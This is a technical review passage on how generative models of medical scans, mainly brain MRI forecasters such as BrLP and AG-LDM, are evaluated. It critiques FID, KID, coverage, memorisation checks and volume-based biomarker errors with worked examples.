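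Gu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, Place, Prior (P³)*, turn that distinction into a test. Their model forecasts breast scans during cancer treatment, in compressed form. They keep the patient's real future scan as the target and change only the history that the model receives. If $\ell$ is the forecast error, they compute

$$\Delta_{\text{patient}} = \mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{other}} - \ell_{\text{own}}], \qquad \Delta_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{average}} - \ell_{\text{own}}],$$

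where "other" means another patient's scan history and "average" means the mean of the forecasts from many patients' histories. A positive $\Delta_{\text{patient}}$ means that the model benefits from the right person's history. Personal forecasting in the stronger sense also needs a positive $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$.

The researchers applied the test to the part of the model that corrects a simpler forecast, leaving that forecast unchanged. Swapping in another patient's history raised the error. In the comparison with the average, the 95% interval for the difference included zero, even though the patients came from a group the researchers had already used to develop the model.

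## Comparing sets of generated and real images

Researchers can check a generator without any follow-up scans by comparing a set of its images with a set of real scans, which may come from different people. Studies of brain forecasting often report a set-level score alongside paired scores. *Align-cDAE* (2026), for example, forecasts Alzheimer's scans and reports the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) alongside SSIM and errors in regional volume. Set-level scores mainly measure realism and variety. They can't measure individual accuracy because they don't match each forecast to its patient.

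### How FID works

FID first passes every image through a neural network, usually Inception-v3, which was trained to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. Researchers take the 2,048 numbers, called features, that the network computes just before it classifies the image. Images with similar shapes and textures should have similar features.

The next step is to summarise each set. The mean $\mu$ holds the average of each feature, and the covariance $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The score is the distance between the two summaries. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) gives the formula as

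$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature of standard deviation $\sigma$, this reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose this feature rises with the size of the ventricles, and that real scans of 76-year-olds have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. If a generator makes every brain too atrophied, with a mean of 12 and the right standard deviation, its FID is 4. A generator that makes nearly the same brain every time, with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1, also has an FID of 4. We therefore can't tell from FID alone which fault a generator has.

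An FID of zero does not mean that the two sets match, either. Suppose 90% of real patients have a feature value of 0 and the other 10%, who are declining fast, have a value of 10. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 3. A generated set in which half the images have a value of −2 and half have 4 has the same mean and standard deviation, so its FID is zero, although it contains no fast decliners. Tam and Engelhardt (2025) raise this objection in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*, arguing that FID treats the features as if they followed a bell curve, while signs of rare disease often lie in the extremes.

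FID also depends on the number of images. Nishankar and colleagues compared one brain MRI generator with one collection of real scans and found an average FID of 169.5 with 25 images in each set and 67.3 with 500. Researchers often use tens of thousands of generated images, far more than the 1,140 test pairs in *Progression as Latent Drift*, so FID values from different studies are rarely comparable. The distance between two sets of real scans is a helpful reference. *MedForj* (2025), which describes a brain MRI generator, reports a distance of about 9.9 for slices of T1-weighted scans.

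### Kernel Inception Distance

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features but does not assume a bell curve. It compares images in pairs with a similarity function called a kernel, usually

$$k(x, y) = \left(1 + \frac{x \cdot y}{d}\right)^3,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the feature lists of two images and $d$ is the number of features. KID is the average similarity between two real images, plus the average between two generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated one. If the sets come from the same distribution, these terms cancel on average.

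With one feature, multiplying out the cube gives

$$\mathrm{KID} = 3(\Delta m_1)^2 + 3(\Delta m_2)^2 + (\Delta m_3)^2,$$

where $\Delta m_1$, $\Delta m_2$ and $\Delta m_3$ are the differences between the two sets in the average value, the average square and the average cube. In the example with the fast decliners, the averages and average squares agree, but the average cube is 100 in the real set and 28 in the generated set. KID is therefore $72^2 = 5{,}184$, where FID was zero. Two sets could still differ in ways that the first three averages don't register.

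KID's expected value does not depend on the number of images. Nishankar and colleagues tested a similar kernel distance on 25 to 500 images, and its average varied by a factor of 1.05, compared with 2.52 for FID. But FID was more repeatable in small samples. With 100 images, FID varied by 3.6% between repeated draws, compared with 6.7% for the kernel distance.

The choice of real scans also matters. When Nishankar and colleagues picked real slices in filename order, the two sets came from different hospitals and scored as different. When they took one slice per person, in random order, the distance between two groups of patients was zero.

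### Precision, recall and coverage

A single distance mixes realism with variety, so researchers have developed scores that separate them. Each image is represented as a point whose position depends on its features, and each real image is surrounded by a ball that just reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball built the same way around the generated images. Coverage is the share of balls around real images that contain at least one generated image.

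For example, a model might draw only the typical pattern of Alzheimer's atrophy. Its images could all look real, which gives high precision, but patients whose hippocampus is spared would have no generated image near theirs, which lowers coverage. Chest X-ray generators show the same kind of gap. *CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of them, and LLM-CXR had the highest precision (0.78) but a recall of only 0.04.

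Recall can rise when generated images are removed. Suppose the real images have feature values 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 and the generated images have values 3.4, 3.6, 6.4 and 6.6. With $k = 1$, the ball around each generated image has a radius of 0.2 and contains no real image, so recall is zero. If the images at 3.6 and 6.6 are deleted, the remaining two are 3 apart, so their balls have a radius of 3 and contain 9 of the 11 real images. Coverage is 4 out of 11 in both cases. Its balls depend only on the real images, so deleting generated images cannot enlarge them.

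Nishankar and colleagues found this effect in brain MRI. After they deleted 80% of the generated images, recall rose from 0.09 to 0.31 and coverage fell from 0.38 to 0.15. They deleted images at random, so every type of image probably remained in smaller numbers, although they describe this as a test of missing types. They showed instead that both scores depend on the size of the generated set, in opposite directions. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) proposes measuring distances without the balls. It measures realism by how far each generated image is from its nearest real ones, and variety by how far each real image is from its nearest generated ones.

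### Which network should supply the features

All these scores depend on the network that computes the features. Inception-v3 was trained on photographs of objects and animals, so many researchers have replaced it with a network trained on medical images. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (Woodland, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this helps.

In one study, researchers trained 16 generators, four on each of four collections of chest X-rays, liver CT, brain tumour MRI and heart MRI. For each generator, they computed the Fréchet distance with 11 networks. Four network designs came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. The other three networks were trained only on ImageNet. Five specialists with medical degrees took a visual Turing test for each generator, judging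 ten real and ten generated images, and three radiologists ranked the chest X-ray generators.

On the chest X-rays, the ImageNet networks ranked the four generators in the same order as the radiologists did. The RadImageNet version of Inception-v3 ranked highest a generator that, according to a thoracic radiologist, had produced several images with obviously distorted anatomy. On liver CT, the RadImageNet networks ranked the generator that readers preferred among the worst.

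The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Woodland and colleagues report a significant correlation between the readers' ratings and the distance computed with one ImageNet network, SwAV. But the correlation was 0.475 with a p-value of 0.064, which is above their significance threshold of 0.05.

On brain MRI, the readers' own rankings were inconsistent, and they mistook about half of each generator's images for real ones. With the RadImageNet version of Inception-v3, one generator's distance from the real data was 1,551 times the distance between two halves of the real data, while the other three generators' distances were 36 to 54 times as large. Readers rated the first generator's images as realistic as real ones. In a 2023 version of the paper, Woodland and colleagues noted that training on this dataset had diverged (become unstable). The medical network may therefore have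 detected a real fault that a reader could not find in ten images. Agreement with readers is a good way to test whether a score measures realism, but not whether it measures variety.

Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (November 2026) tested the networks against known faults instead of human opinion in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, using lung CT scans and chest X-rays. They split the real images into groups with no patient in common, kept one group as the reference and damaged another at four levels of severity. They changed the brightness, blurred the images, added noise, repeated CT slices, resized organs, removed types of case, duplicated cases and inserted copies. Including the unchanged controls, there were 233 settings.

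A score counted as detecting a fault only if it got reliably worse over repeated samples, and by more than it normally varied between sets of undamaged images. No score detected every fault. Changing the network altered whether a score detected a fault, or how severe the fault had to be for the score to detect it, in 105 of 279 comparisons on CT and 107 of 176 on X-rays. On X-rays, the RadImageNet network detected brightness changes at lower severity, while the ImageNet network was more sensitive to poor image quality, missing types of image and distorted anatomy.

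The network also affected which generator ranked first. Seyfarth and colleagues trained 24 X-ray generators and ranked them by FID with each of the two networks. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.45.

Nishankar and colleagues tested a third kind of network on brain MRI: RadioDINO, which learned from RadImageNet without labels. Its features separated real brain slices from generated ones with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Inception-v3 scored 0.56, and CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, scored 0.58. The RadImageNet networks that did badly in Woodland and colleagues' study learned by classifying labelled images, so the training method may matter as much as the images.

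Measured with CLIP's features, generated chest CT images were also closer to real brain MRI than a weak brain MRI generator's images were. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the weak generator made a different type of MRI scan from those in the real set.

Together, these studies don't support choosing a network just because it was trained on medical data. A better reason to trust a network is that it detected relevant faults planted in the same type of scan. Woodland and colleagues also warn against scores based on a developer's own private network, because the developer then influences the measure used to judge its own product. *Progression as Latent Drift* computed FID with both I3D, a network designed for video, and its own Alzheimer's classifier. Woodland and colleagues' concern applies to the classifier, though reporting both scores makes the result easier to check.

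### Faults that the scores miss

The most relevant planted faults for brain scans come from Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*. They damaged real MRI scans of brain tumours and brain blood vessels, then compared a range of set-level scores with how well software could segment the images. Generated images have no correct segmentation to compare with, so they trained another network to estimate the quality, on a scale up to 1. These are their results at the strongest setting of each fault:

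| Planted fault | FID and KID | Estimated segmentation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Noise typical of MRI | Worse | 0.907 to 0.451 |
| Blurred tumour edges | Hardly changed | 0.948 to 0.845 |
| 45% of images replaced by training copies | Better | 0.907 to 0.909 |
| A rare type of artery layout removed | Better | 0.907 to 0.904 |
| Impossible contrast between grey and white matter | Worse | 0.907 to 0.908 |

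FID and KID scores were better for image sets with two serious faults, copying and the loss of a rare type. In that type, which made up about 20% of the original set, an artery at the base of the brain is absent. Recall was a better warning sign here, while the segmentation score hardly changed. The segmentation score also did not detect the impossible contrast, so an image can be useful for one task and still be wrong.

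The evidence on blurred tumour edges is less clear than it looks. Deo and colleagues present it in a chart that standardises the changes across 19 scores. In each row, one clustering score is about 4.2, the highest value that one of 19 standardised numbers can reach. This forces the other 18 to about −0.2, whatever their actual size. The chart therefore shows that FID changed much less than the clustering score, but not how much it changed. Deo and colleagues do describe the changes from the baseline as negligible, and a small blurred area should have little effect on features that summarise an entire image.

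Seyfarth and colleagues also found missing types of case difficult to detect in both CT and X-rays. Adding a second score sometimes helped. For missing types on CT, FID alone could not predict how severe the fault was, but FID combined with a measure of how spread out the images were explained 73% of the variation in severity. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

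### Copied training images and the M3-Score

A generator that reproduces its training images can score well on realism and variety without having learned to make new brains. Its forecast for a patient could show the brain of someone in the training data, which also threatens that person's privacy. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a study by Dar and colleagues that found signs of memorisation for about 37% of patient scans in models of CT, MRI and X-ray images. It also cites Akbar and colleagues, who found that diffusion models were more likely than an adversarial network to memorise brain MRI and chest X-rays, especially from small datasets.

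Seyfarth and colleagues found that choosing a generator by FID can worsen the copying of training scans. They compared the CT generator with the lowest FID with one chosen because its autoencoder rebuilt real scans most accurately. A copy detector matched 380 of the 800 training scans to images from the low-FID generator, and 257 to images from the other. Some matches are probably chance resemblances, because the researchers set the threshold by comparing training scans with only 39 scans of other patients, while each training scan could match any of 800 generated images. The detector did find exact copies that they had inserted on purpose, which none of the standard scores did reliably.

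Nishankar and colleagues designed the M3-Score to report realism, copying and coverage separately. All three parts use RadioDINO. The realism part is a kernel distance like KID, with a kernel that makes the distance zero only when the two distributions are identical. The copying rate is the share of generated images that are closer to a real image than a typical real image is to its nearest real neighbour. Coverage works as described above, with $k = 5$.

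The test used brain tumour scans of a type called FLAIR, which shows fluid as dark and many kinds of damaged tissue as bright. The reference was 500 slices from 500 people.

| Set compared with the reference | Realism distance | Copying rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real slices from other people | 0 | 0.478 | 0.970 |
| Images from a diffusion model | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.384 |
| The same, with half replaced by near-copies of real slices | 0.017 | 0.506 | 0.982 |

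The diffusion model's images were fairly close to the real ones but covered only 38% of them, which a single score would have hidden. As the researchers increased the share of inserted copies, the copying rate rose in step. The realism distance also fell and coverage rose, so copying made the set look better on both measures.

The copying rate is flawed, though, because new real slices score 0.478, almost the same as a set in which half the images are copies. The threshold is the median distance between real neighbours, so about half of all new real images fall below it. A perfect generator would therefore appear to copy heavily. A much stricter threshold would separate new images from copies. The test also compared the generated images with only 500 of the 38,781 training slices, so it could have missed copies of the rest.

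### Why a set-level score says nothing about one patient

FID, KID, precision, recall and coverage compare sets of images, so they don't measure whether each forecast matches its patient. If a model forecasts scans for 500 patients and every patient is given someone else's forecast, all five scores stay the same because the set contains the same 500 images. The 500 real follow-up scans would get a perfect FID even if each were assigned to the wrong patient. The no-change forecast could also score well, since it consists of real scans.

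Nishankar and colleagues offer a score for individual images, which measures the distance between an image's features and the average features of the real images. The score indicates how typical an image is, so, like any check that favors typical decline, it can give a correct forecast for an unusual patient a worse score.

Averaging can also hide a serious local error. For a feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, changing one of 1,000 generated images to a badly wrong value of 10 raises the FID from zero to about 0.0024. Shifting the feature by 0.05 in every generated image, which no reader would notice, raises it by about the same amount. The features also describe a whole slice or scan, so an error confined to the hippocampus may barely change them.

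The M3-Score reacts more to changes in diseased tissue than Inception-based scores do, but it can still miss them. Nishankar and colleagues added noise only inside tumours, using outlines drawn by experts. Strong noise raised their realism distance 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the same noise in a matching area of healthy tissue, compared with about 1.1 times for scores based on Inception-v3. With weaker noise, their distance stayed at zero.

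In another test, Nishankar and colleagues put a black square in the middle of every real slice. The distance between these slices and the intact ones was 0.044 on their score, lower than the 0.073 for the diffusion model's complete brains, while FID roughly tripled. They see this as evidence that their score is robust to artefacts, but it is worrying for anyone who wants to detect missing anatomy.

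### What the scores are good for

Set-level scores are quick to compute and reliably detect faults that affect all the images. When Nishankar and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise or blur to brain slices, FID, KID and their own distance measure rose at every step. The scores are therefore useful for comparing versions of a generator during development, as long as the real images, the network and the number of images stay the same.

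Generated images with a lower FID can be more useful. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) compared two generators with FIDs of 41 and 73. The images with the lower FID were also closer to real ones in standard measures of texture and brightness. A classifier trained on them to recognise 19 conditions scored 0.47, compared with 0.43 for one trained on the other set and 0.72 for one trained on real images, so even the better set was a poor substitute for real images. Developers can also train a generator to reduce the Fréchet distance directly, as in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, and a low distance is then no longer independent evidence of quality.

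The scores are more informative when the two sets match in age and diagnosis. *FlowLet* (2026), which generates brain MRI for a given age, also computes its scores within age bands, such as 65 to 80. Dutt and colleagues compute theirs for each disease, because healthy images can dominate an average. For forecasting, comparing generated and real scans of 76-year-olds with Alzheimer's disease gives at least a rough check of disease consistency.

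A simulated placebo group needs to be right only on average, but if a trial judges a drug by brain shrinkage, the group must have the right brain volumes. FID is a poor guide to whether it does. Across Seyfarth and colleagues' 27 CT generators, FID explained at most 12% of the variation in how well the generated organ volumes matched the real ones. Researchers would need to compare the distributions of regional brain volumes directly.

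## Measuring brain volumes and shrinkage in generated scans

To check brain volumes, researchers run the same segmentation software on the generated scan and the real follow-up scan, then compare the volumes. This biomarker check (a biomarker is a measurable sign of disease, here the size of a brain structure) detects small changes that SSIM and FID mostly miss. The results are easy to misread because some models receive the same volumes on which researchers later score them, and the software also makes errors.

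### From two scans to a volume error

FSL and FreeSurfer are long-established segmentation packages, and SynthSeg is a newer neural network designed for scans of any contrast and resolution. The volume changes to be measured are small. An average Alzheimer's patient's hippocampi lose 0.18 mL in a year. BrLP works on scans with points 1.5 mm apart, so each point represents 0.0034 mL and the yearly loss is about 53 points.

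Heads differ in size, so researchers usually divide by total brain volume. Ravi and colleagues, who proposed this check for their adversarial network 4D-DANI-Net, define the error for one person and one structure as

$$E = 100 \times \left| \frac{\hat{V}}{\hat{T}} - \frac{V}{T} \right|,$$

where $V$ is the volume of the structure and $T$ that of the whole brain in the real follow-up scan, and $\hat{V}$ and $\hat{T}$ are the same volumes in the generated scan. They then average $E$ over people. An error of 0.03 means that the structure's share of the brain was off by 0.03 percentage points.

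Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the error, so a model that makes every hippocampus too large can score the same as one that makes half of them too large and half too small. Dividing by $T$ hides errors of scale. If every structure in a generated brain is 20% too small, every share is still correct and $E$ is zero.

Errors of that size occur in images that score well on similarity. *Controllable Generative Model for Brain Evolution* forecasts the scans of healthy people about two years ahead with an SSIM of 0.93, well above the five earlier models in its comparison. However, FreeSurfer measurements of the real and generated follow-up scans of 40 people differed by 19.8% in average total brain volume, 24% in cortical grey matter and 26% in cerebral white matter. *Patterns of progressive atrophy vary with age in Alzheimer's disease patients* reports that a healthy older person's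 brain shrinks by about 6 mL a year. At that rate, an error of 19.8% in a brain of 1,100 mL is equivalent to about 36 years of ageing.

The left hippocampus differed by only 2%, but this compares group averages, so larger errors for individuals may have cancelled out. Because the error in the rest of the brain was much larger, the hippocampus's share of brain volume would be wrong by roughly a fifth. Papers that report volume errors as shares of brain volume should also report the error in total brain volume.

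### A comparison with models that produce no image

Ravi and colleagues tested 4D-DANI-Net on 170 ADNI participants with at least two years of follow-up, measuring volumes with FSL. They also trained ordinary regressions to predict the volumes without generating a scan. These included a support vector regression, which fits a flexible curve to the data, and a mixed-effects model, which fits a group trend and lets individuals deviate from it. The table gives average errors as a percentage of total brain volume. For both regressions, it uses the version that excluded 20% of the data as outliers.

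| Structure | 4D-DANI-Net | Support vector regression | Mixed-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hippocampus | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| Right hippocampus | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Fluid in the ventricles | 0.257 | 0.675 | 0.555 |
| Outer grey matter | 0.771 | 1.406 | 1.461 |
| All grey matter | 0.829 | 1.539 | 1.527 |
| All white matter | 0.829 | 1.557 | 1.526 |

The image model was much better on the large structures, but a support vector regression matched or slightly beat it on both the left and right hippocampus, the structure of most interest in Alzheimer's disease. Ravi and colleagues conclude that simple models are adequate for small regions. They list only age, sex and diagnosis as the regression's inputs. If it had no baseline volume, it predicted the same hippocampal volume for everyone of the same age, sex and diagnosis, and the image model did no better despite starting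 from each person's own scan.

Regression can also fail. Before the researchers removed the outliers, the mixed-effects model's average error for the left hippocampus was 35% of total brain volume, though that structure makes up less than 1% of the brain.

The errors for grey and white matter are identical in size. Ravi and colleagues report that they have opposite signs and attribute them to blurring at the boundary between the tissues. Arithmetic alone could produce the same result. If total brain volume is the sum of grey and white matter, their shares add up to 100%, so any excess in one equals the shortfall in the other and the two rows are not independent measurements.

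The researchers removed parts of the model one at a time, and the results suggest that much of the error had little to do with forecasting. One part, a super-resolution network, sharpens the blurred image at the end of the process and contains no information about ageing. Removing it raised the error for the left hippocampus from 0.029 to 0.060. About half of the larger error therefore came from blur, which presumably led the software to draw the boundary of the hippocampus in the wrong place.

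### BrLP's error in years of shrinkage

Puglisi and colleagues used SynthSeg to run the same kind of check on BrLP. The table shows the average errors on their own test set, as a percentage of total brain volume, when each model worked from a single scan. The second column shows whether BrLP receives a predicted volume for that structure as conditioning.

| Structure | Volume fed to BrLP | 4D-DANI-Net | CounterSynth | BrLP |
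|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Yes | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Amygdala | Yes | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Lateral ventricles | Yes | 0.257 | 0.310 | 0.248 |
| Thalamus | No | 0.038 | 0.127 | 0.029 |
| Cerebrospinal fluid | No | 1.081 | 0.881 | 0.825 |

BrLP is clearly ahead on the hippocampus and slightly ahead on the ventricles, while CounterSynth is marginally better on the amygdala. The table doesn't show whether 0.022% is a good result, because a percentage of total brain volume has no obvious clinical meaning. The result would be easier to judge if it were expressed in years of typical shrinkage.

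BrLP's error for the hippocampus was 0.017% of brain volume in healthy people and 0.031% in people with Alzheimer's disease. If the brain is 1,100 mL and the figures cover both hippocampi, these errors are 0.19 mL and 0.34 mL. *Patterns of progressive atrophy* reports that the two hippocampi together lose an average of 0.06 mL a year in healthy people and 0.18 mL in patients. BrLP's error therefore equals about three years of shrinkage in a healthy person and two years in a patient.

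That conversion overstates the change because the whole brain is shrinking too. In the same study, the whole brain lost about 6 mL a year in healthy people and 14 mL in patients. If a patient's hippocampi measure 6 mL, their share of the brain falls in one year from 6.00/1,100 to 5.82/1,086, or by only 0.0095 percentage points. For a healthy person with hippocampi of 7 mL, the fall is about 0.0020 points.

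| | Healthy | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| BrLP's hippocampal error (% of brain volume) | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| The same error in a brain of 1,100 mL | 0.19 mL | 0.34 mL |
| Years of typical loss, counting millilitres | 3 | 2 |
| Years of typical change in the hippocampus's share | 9 | 3 |

The last row is the fairer comparison if total brain volume means tissue only. If it includes the fluid-filled ventricles, which widen as tissue disappears, the total falls more slowly and the answer lies between the two rows. The healthy figure also depends on the assumed size of the hippocampus, and is seven years if the starting volume is 6 mL instead of 7 mL.

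BrLP appears to beat a no-change forecast in patients, but might not in healthy people. Over 4.3 years, the average gap between first and later scans in its data, a patient's hippocampal share falls by about 0.04 points, so a no-change forecast would have an average error of at least that much. BrLP's error of 0.031 is better, provided the patients' follow-up was as long as everyone else's. In healthy people the typical fall is only 0.009 points, about half of BrLP's error in that group. The no-change forecast might therefore do better there, depending on how much healthy people vary and how noisy the measurements are. Puglisi and colleagues don't report the no-change forecast's error.

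Volume errors from different papers are hard to compare. 4D-DANI-Net's hippocampal error was about 0.03% in both tables above, but 0.118% when Wan and colleagues ran it on ADNI. Wan and colleagues' percentages are relative to head size instead of brain volume, which should have made the error smaller, so the difference probably comes from how each group trained the model or from the people and follow-up times in the test.

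### Giving the model the wrong diagnosis

A low average error does not show that a forecast follows the course of a disease. Puglisi and colleagues tested this more directly by relabeling all the Alzheimer's patients in the test set as healthy and comparing BrLP's forecasts with those made under the correct diagnosis.

| Score, from a single scan | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
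| SSIM | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| MSE | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Hippocampal error | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| Amygdala error | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Lateral ventricle error | 0.372 | 0.382 |
| Cerebrospinal fluid error | 0.761 | 0.833 |
| Thalamus error | 0.028 | 0.027 |

SSIM and MSE did not change. By those scores, a forecast of healthy ageing for a patient with dementia is as good as a forecast of dementia, so neither score can establish disease consistency. Volume errors did change, and in the expected places. They rose significantly (in the statistical sense) for the hippocampus, amygdala and cerebrospinal fluid, but did not rise for the thalamus.

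BrLP seems to respond to the diagnosis in the right direction but too weakly. The average absolute error can't rise by more than the forecasts move on average, so a rise of 0.004 points means that the wrong label moved them by at least that much. If the errors under the correct label followed a bell curve centred on zero, a shift of about 0.02 points would be needed to produce the same rise. But at the rates used above, four years of Alzheimer's disease should lower the hippocampus's share of the brain by about 0.03 points more than four years of healthy ageing. Based on other results, Puglisi and colleagues also think that BrLP probably underestimates progression in patients.

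The diagnosis affects the image directly, as an input to the image generator, and indirectly, through the auxiliary model that uses it to predict the five regional volumes. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. When BrLP had several earlier scans, the wrong diagnosis raised the hippocampal error only from 0.026 to 0.028, which was not significant. Puglisi and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary model could then estimate the person's true rate of decline from past visits. If so, much of the sign of disease in the image comes from the auxiliary model, and the diagnosis given to the image generator matters little.

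Wan and colleagues designed a stronger version of the test, which reports the direction of change. They took 200 pairs of scans, each pair more than seven years apart, from people who stayed healthy. From each baseline scan they generated two future scans, one assuming the person stayed healthy and one assuming they developed Alzheimer's disease. They measured the percentage change in each structure with SynthSeg and compared it with the change in a separate group of 93 people who did develop the disease.

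AG-LDM's developers compared their model with their own run of BrLP. Under the Alzheimer's label, the hippocampus shrank by 7.3% in AG-LDM's forecasts but grew by 8.1% in BrLP's. Under the healthy label, it shrank by 5.2% in AG-LDM's forecasts. The ventricles widened by 62.0% in the real patients and by 34.8% in AG-LDM's forecasts, but narrowed by 12.1% in BrLP's. BrLP's forecasts were nearly identical under the two labels.

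A hippocampus that grows under an Alzheimer's label is clearly inconsistent with the disease. But this result comes from a rival group, Wan and colleagues, running BrLP, and it is hard to reconcile with the original paper by Puglisi and colleagues. Growth of 8% in healthy people would imply a hippocampal error of at least 0.04% of brain volume, more than twice what Puglisi and colleagues found. Wan and colleagues measured an error of 0.044% for BrLP in their own accuracy test, so their version of the model consistently behaved differently from the original.

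AG-LDM predicts changes in the right direction but makes them too slow. Its 7.3% loss over more than seven years is less than a typical patient would lose in two years at the 4.66% annual rate reported in *Novel insights into brain lipid metabolism in Alzheimer's disease*. Some of that gap is expected, because people who start out healthy spend part of the interval without dementia. The ventricles can be compared more directly with those of real people who made the same transition, and AG-LDM produced little more than half of the real widening.

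### Comparing groups of brains by volume

Researchers can also compare volumes between a set of generated brains and a set of real ones, as FID does with network features. This works for generators that start from noise and depict no specific person. Validating a simulated placebo group also requires this kind of evidence.

Cohen's *d* is the simplest such measure. For one structure, it is the difference between the average volumes divided by the spread:

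$$d = \frac{\bar{V}_g - \bar{V}_r}{s},$$

where $\bar{V}_g$ and $\bar{V}_r$ are the averages of the generated and real sets and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model*, compared 400 generated brains with 400 real ones, using FreeSurfer to measure each region of the cortex. Following earlier work, they treated an absolute value below 0.2 as good agreement and a value above 0.5 as a large deviation. Their model stayed below 0.2 in 62.8% of regions and exceeded 0.5 in one, the lateral occipital cortex (0.53). An earlier model, BrainSyn, exceeded 0.5 in 24% of regions and reached 1.54 at the frontal pole, the very front of the brain.

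Those thresholds are loose for a slow disease. If hippocampal volume has a standard deviation of 0.8 mL among patients, a *d* of 0.2 is 0.16 mL, which the average patient loses in nearly a year, and a *d* of 0.5 is more than two years' loss. Since *d* compares only averages, a generator that produced the same average brain 400 times could have a *d* of zero.

Generators tend to produce brains that vary less than real ones. *MedForj* trained six versions of a brain MRI generator on the same 72,659 scans, changing only the training method, and used SynthSeg to measure the volumes of six structures in 1,000 generated brains from each. Two versions had average volumes close to the real ones but varied less than real brains on all six structures. In the worst case, the standard deviation was 0.71 times the real value, so about half of the natural variance was missing. A third version, trained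 with flow matching, had accurate averages and a realistic spread, with standard deviations between 0.88 and 1.19 times the real ones.

The same study tested each structure in 1,000 equal-sized draws with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions. The test could not distinguish the flow-matching brains from real ones in 85% of draws for the thalamus and 91% for the cerebellar cortex. For the cerebral cortex and the ventricles, two of the places where Alzheimer's disease is most visible, no version exceeded 8%.

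In forecasting, a narrow spread isn't always a fault. Let $Y$ be a person's future volume and $X$ everything known at baseline. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)].$$

The best single forecast for each person is the average outcome given their baseline data, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. The variance of these forecasts is lower than that of real outcomes by exactly the amount the baseline data don't explain. A model that averages many runs, as BrLP does, should therefore produce volumes that vary too little between people. This is harmless when informing one patient, but it would mislead someone planning a trial, because the number of participants needed is proportional to the variance of the outcome. If the baseline data explain 64% of the variance in hippocampal loss, a placebo group made of averaged forecasts has 0.8 times the real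 standard deviation, and the planner would recruit 36% too few people. A simulated group should use single runs instead.

Checking structures one at a time also misses errors in how they vary together. Real patients with small hippocampi tend to have large ventricles. Suppose the correlation between the two volumes is −0.6 in real patients and zero in a generated set, while each structure's average and spread match. Cohen's *d* is then zero for both structures, although the generated set contains too many scans with small hippocampi and small ventricles.

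WASABI (Wasserstein-Based Anatomical Brain Index) detects this fault. It represents each brain as a point whose coordinates are the volumes of its structures, adjusted for head size. The score is the least total work needed to move the cloud of generated points onto the cloud of real ones. When the volumes follow bell curves, the score can be calculated with the FID formula from the previous section, using volumes in place of network features. In the example just given, the squared distance is about 0.2, the same as for an error of 0.45 standard deviations in the average volume of one structure.

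The raw score has no natural scale, so *MedForj* also computed the distance between two halves of the real data for comparison. The version with the best score was still 6.4 times as far from the real brains as the halves were from each other. It was also one of the two versions with too little variation, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test distinguished it from real brains on nearly every draw for five of the six structures. The two measures ranked the generators differently, so researchers who report only one can choose the more flattering.

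Wan and colleagues used WASABI to evaluate forecasts on 18 regional volumes. On ADNI, AG-LDM scored 0.44, CounterSynth 3.66, BrLP 8.25 and 4D-DANI-Net 14.83 (all × 10⁻⁴). BrLP also had the lowest volume errors for the ventricles and thalamus, which Wan and colleagues interpret as getting a few structures right at the expense of the whole brain. That is plausible, since BrLP is conditioned on only five regions. But they don't report the distance between sets of real scans, so it is unclear how far from normal a score of 8.25 is. The score also comes from the same run in which BrLP enlarged the hippocampus.

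*FlowLet* combines the paired and group approaches by pairing each of 500 generated brains with a different real person of the same age. FastSurfer, a neural-network alternative to FreeSurfer, then labels 95 regions in both brains. One of the scores is the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two regions overlap, from 0 to 1. The stated reason for the pairing is that a generator that keeps producing the same brain can't match 500 different people.

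Suppose a structure's volume has variance $\sigma^2$ among people of one age. The expected squared difference between two randomly chosen people is $2\sigma^2$, but between a random person and the average brain it is only $\sigma^2$. A perfect generator makes brains like those of random people, so when generated brains are paired with real ones, a generator that always returned the average brain would score better. Overlap scores don't follow this formula exactly, but an average shape also tends to overlap well with everyone's. Researchers who use this pairing should therefore report the score for real brains paired with other real brains, and treat a better score than that as a warning.

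### Volumes that researchers feed in and then measure

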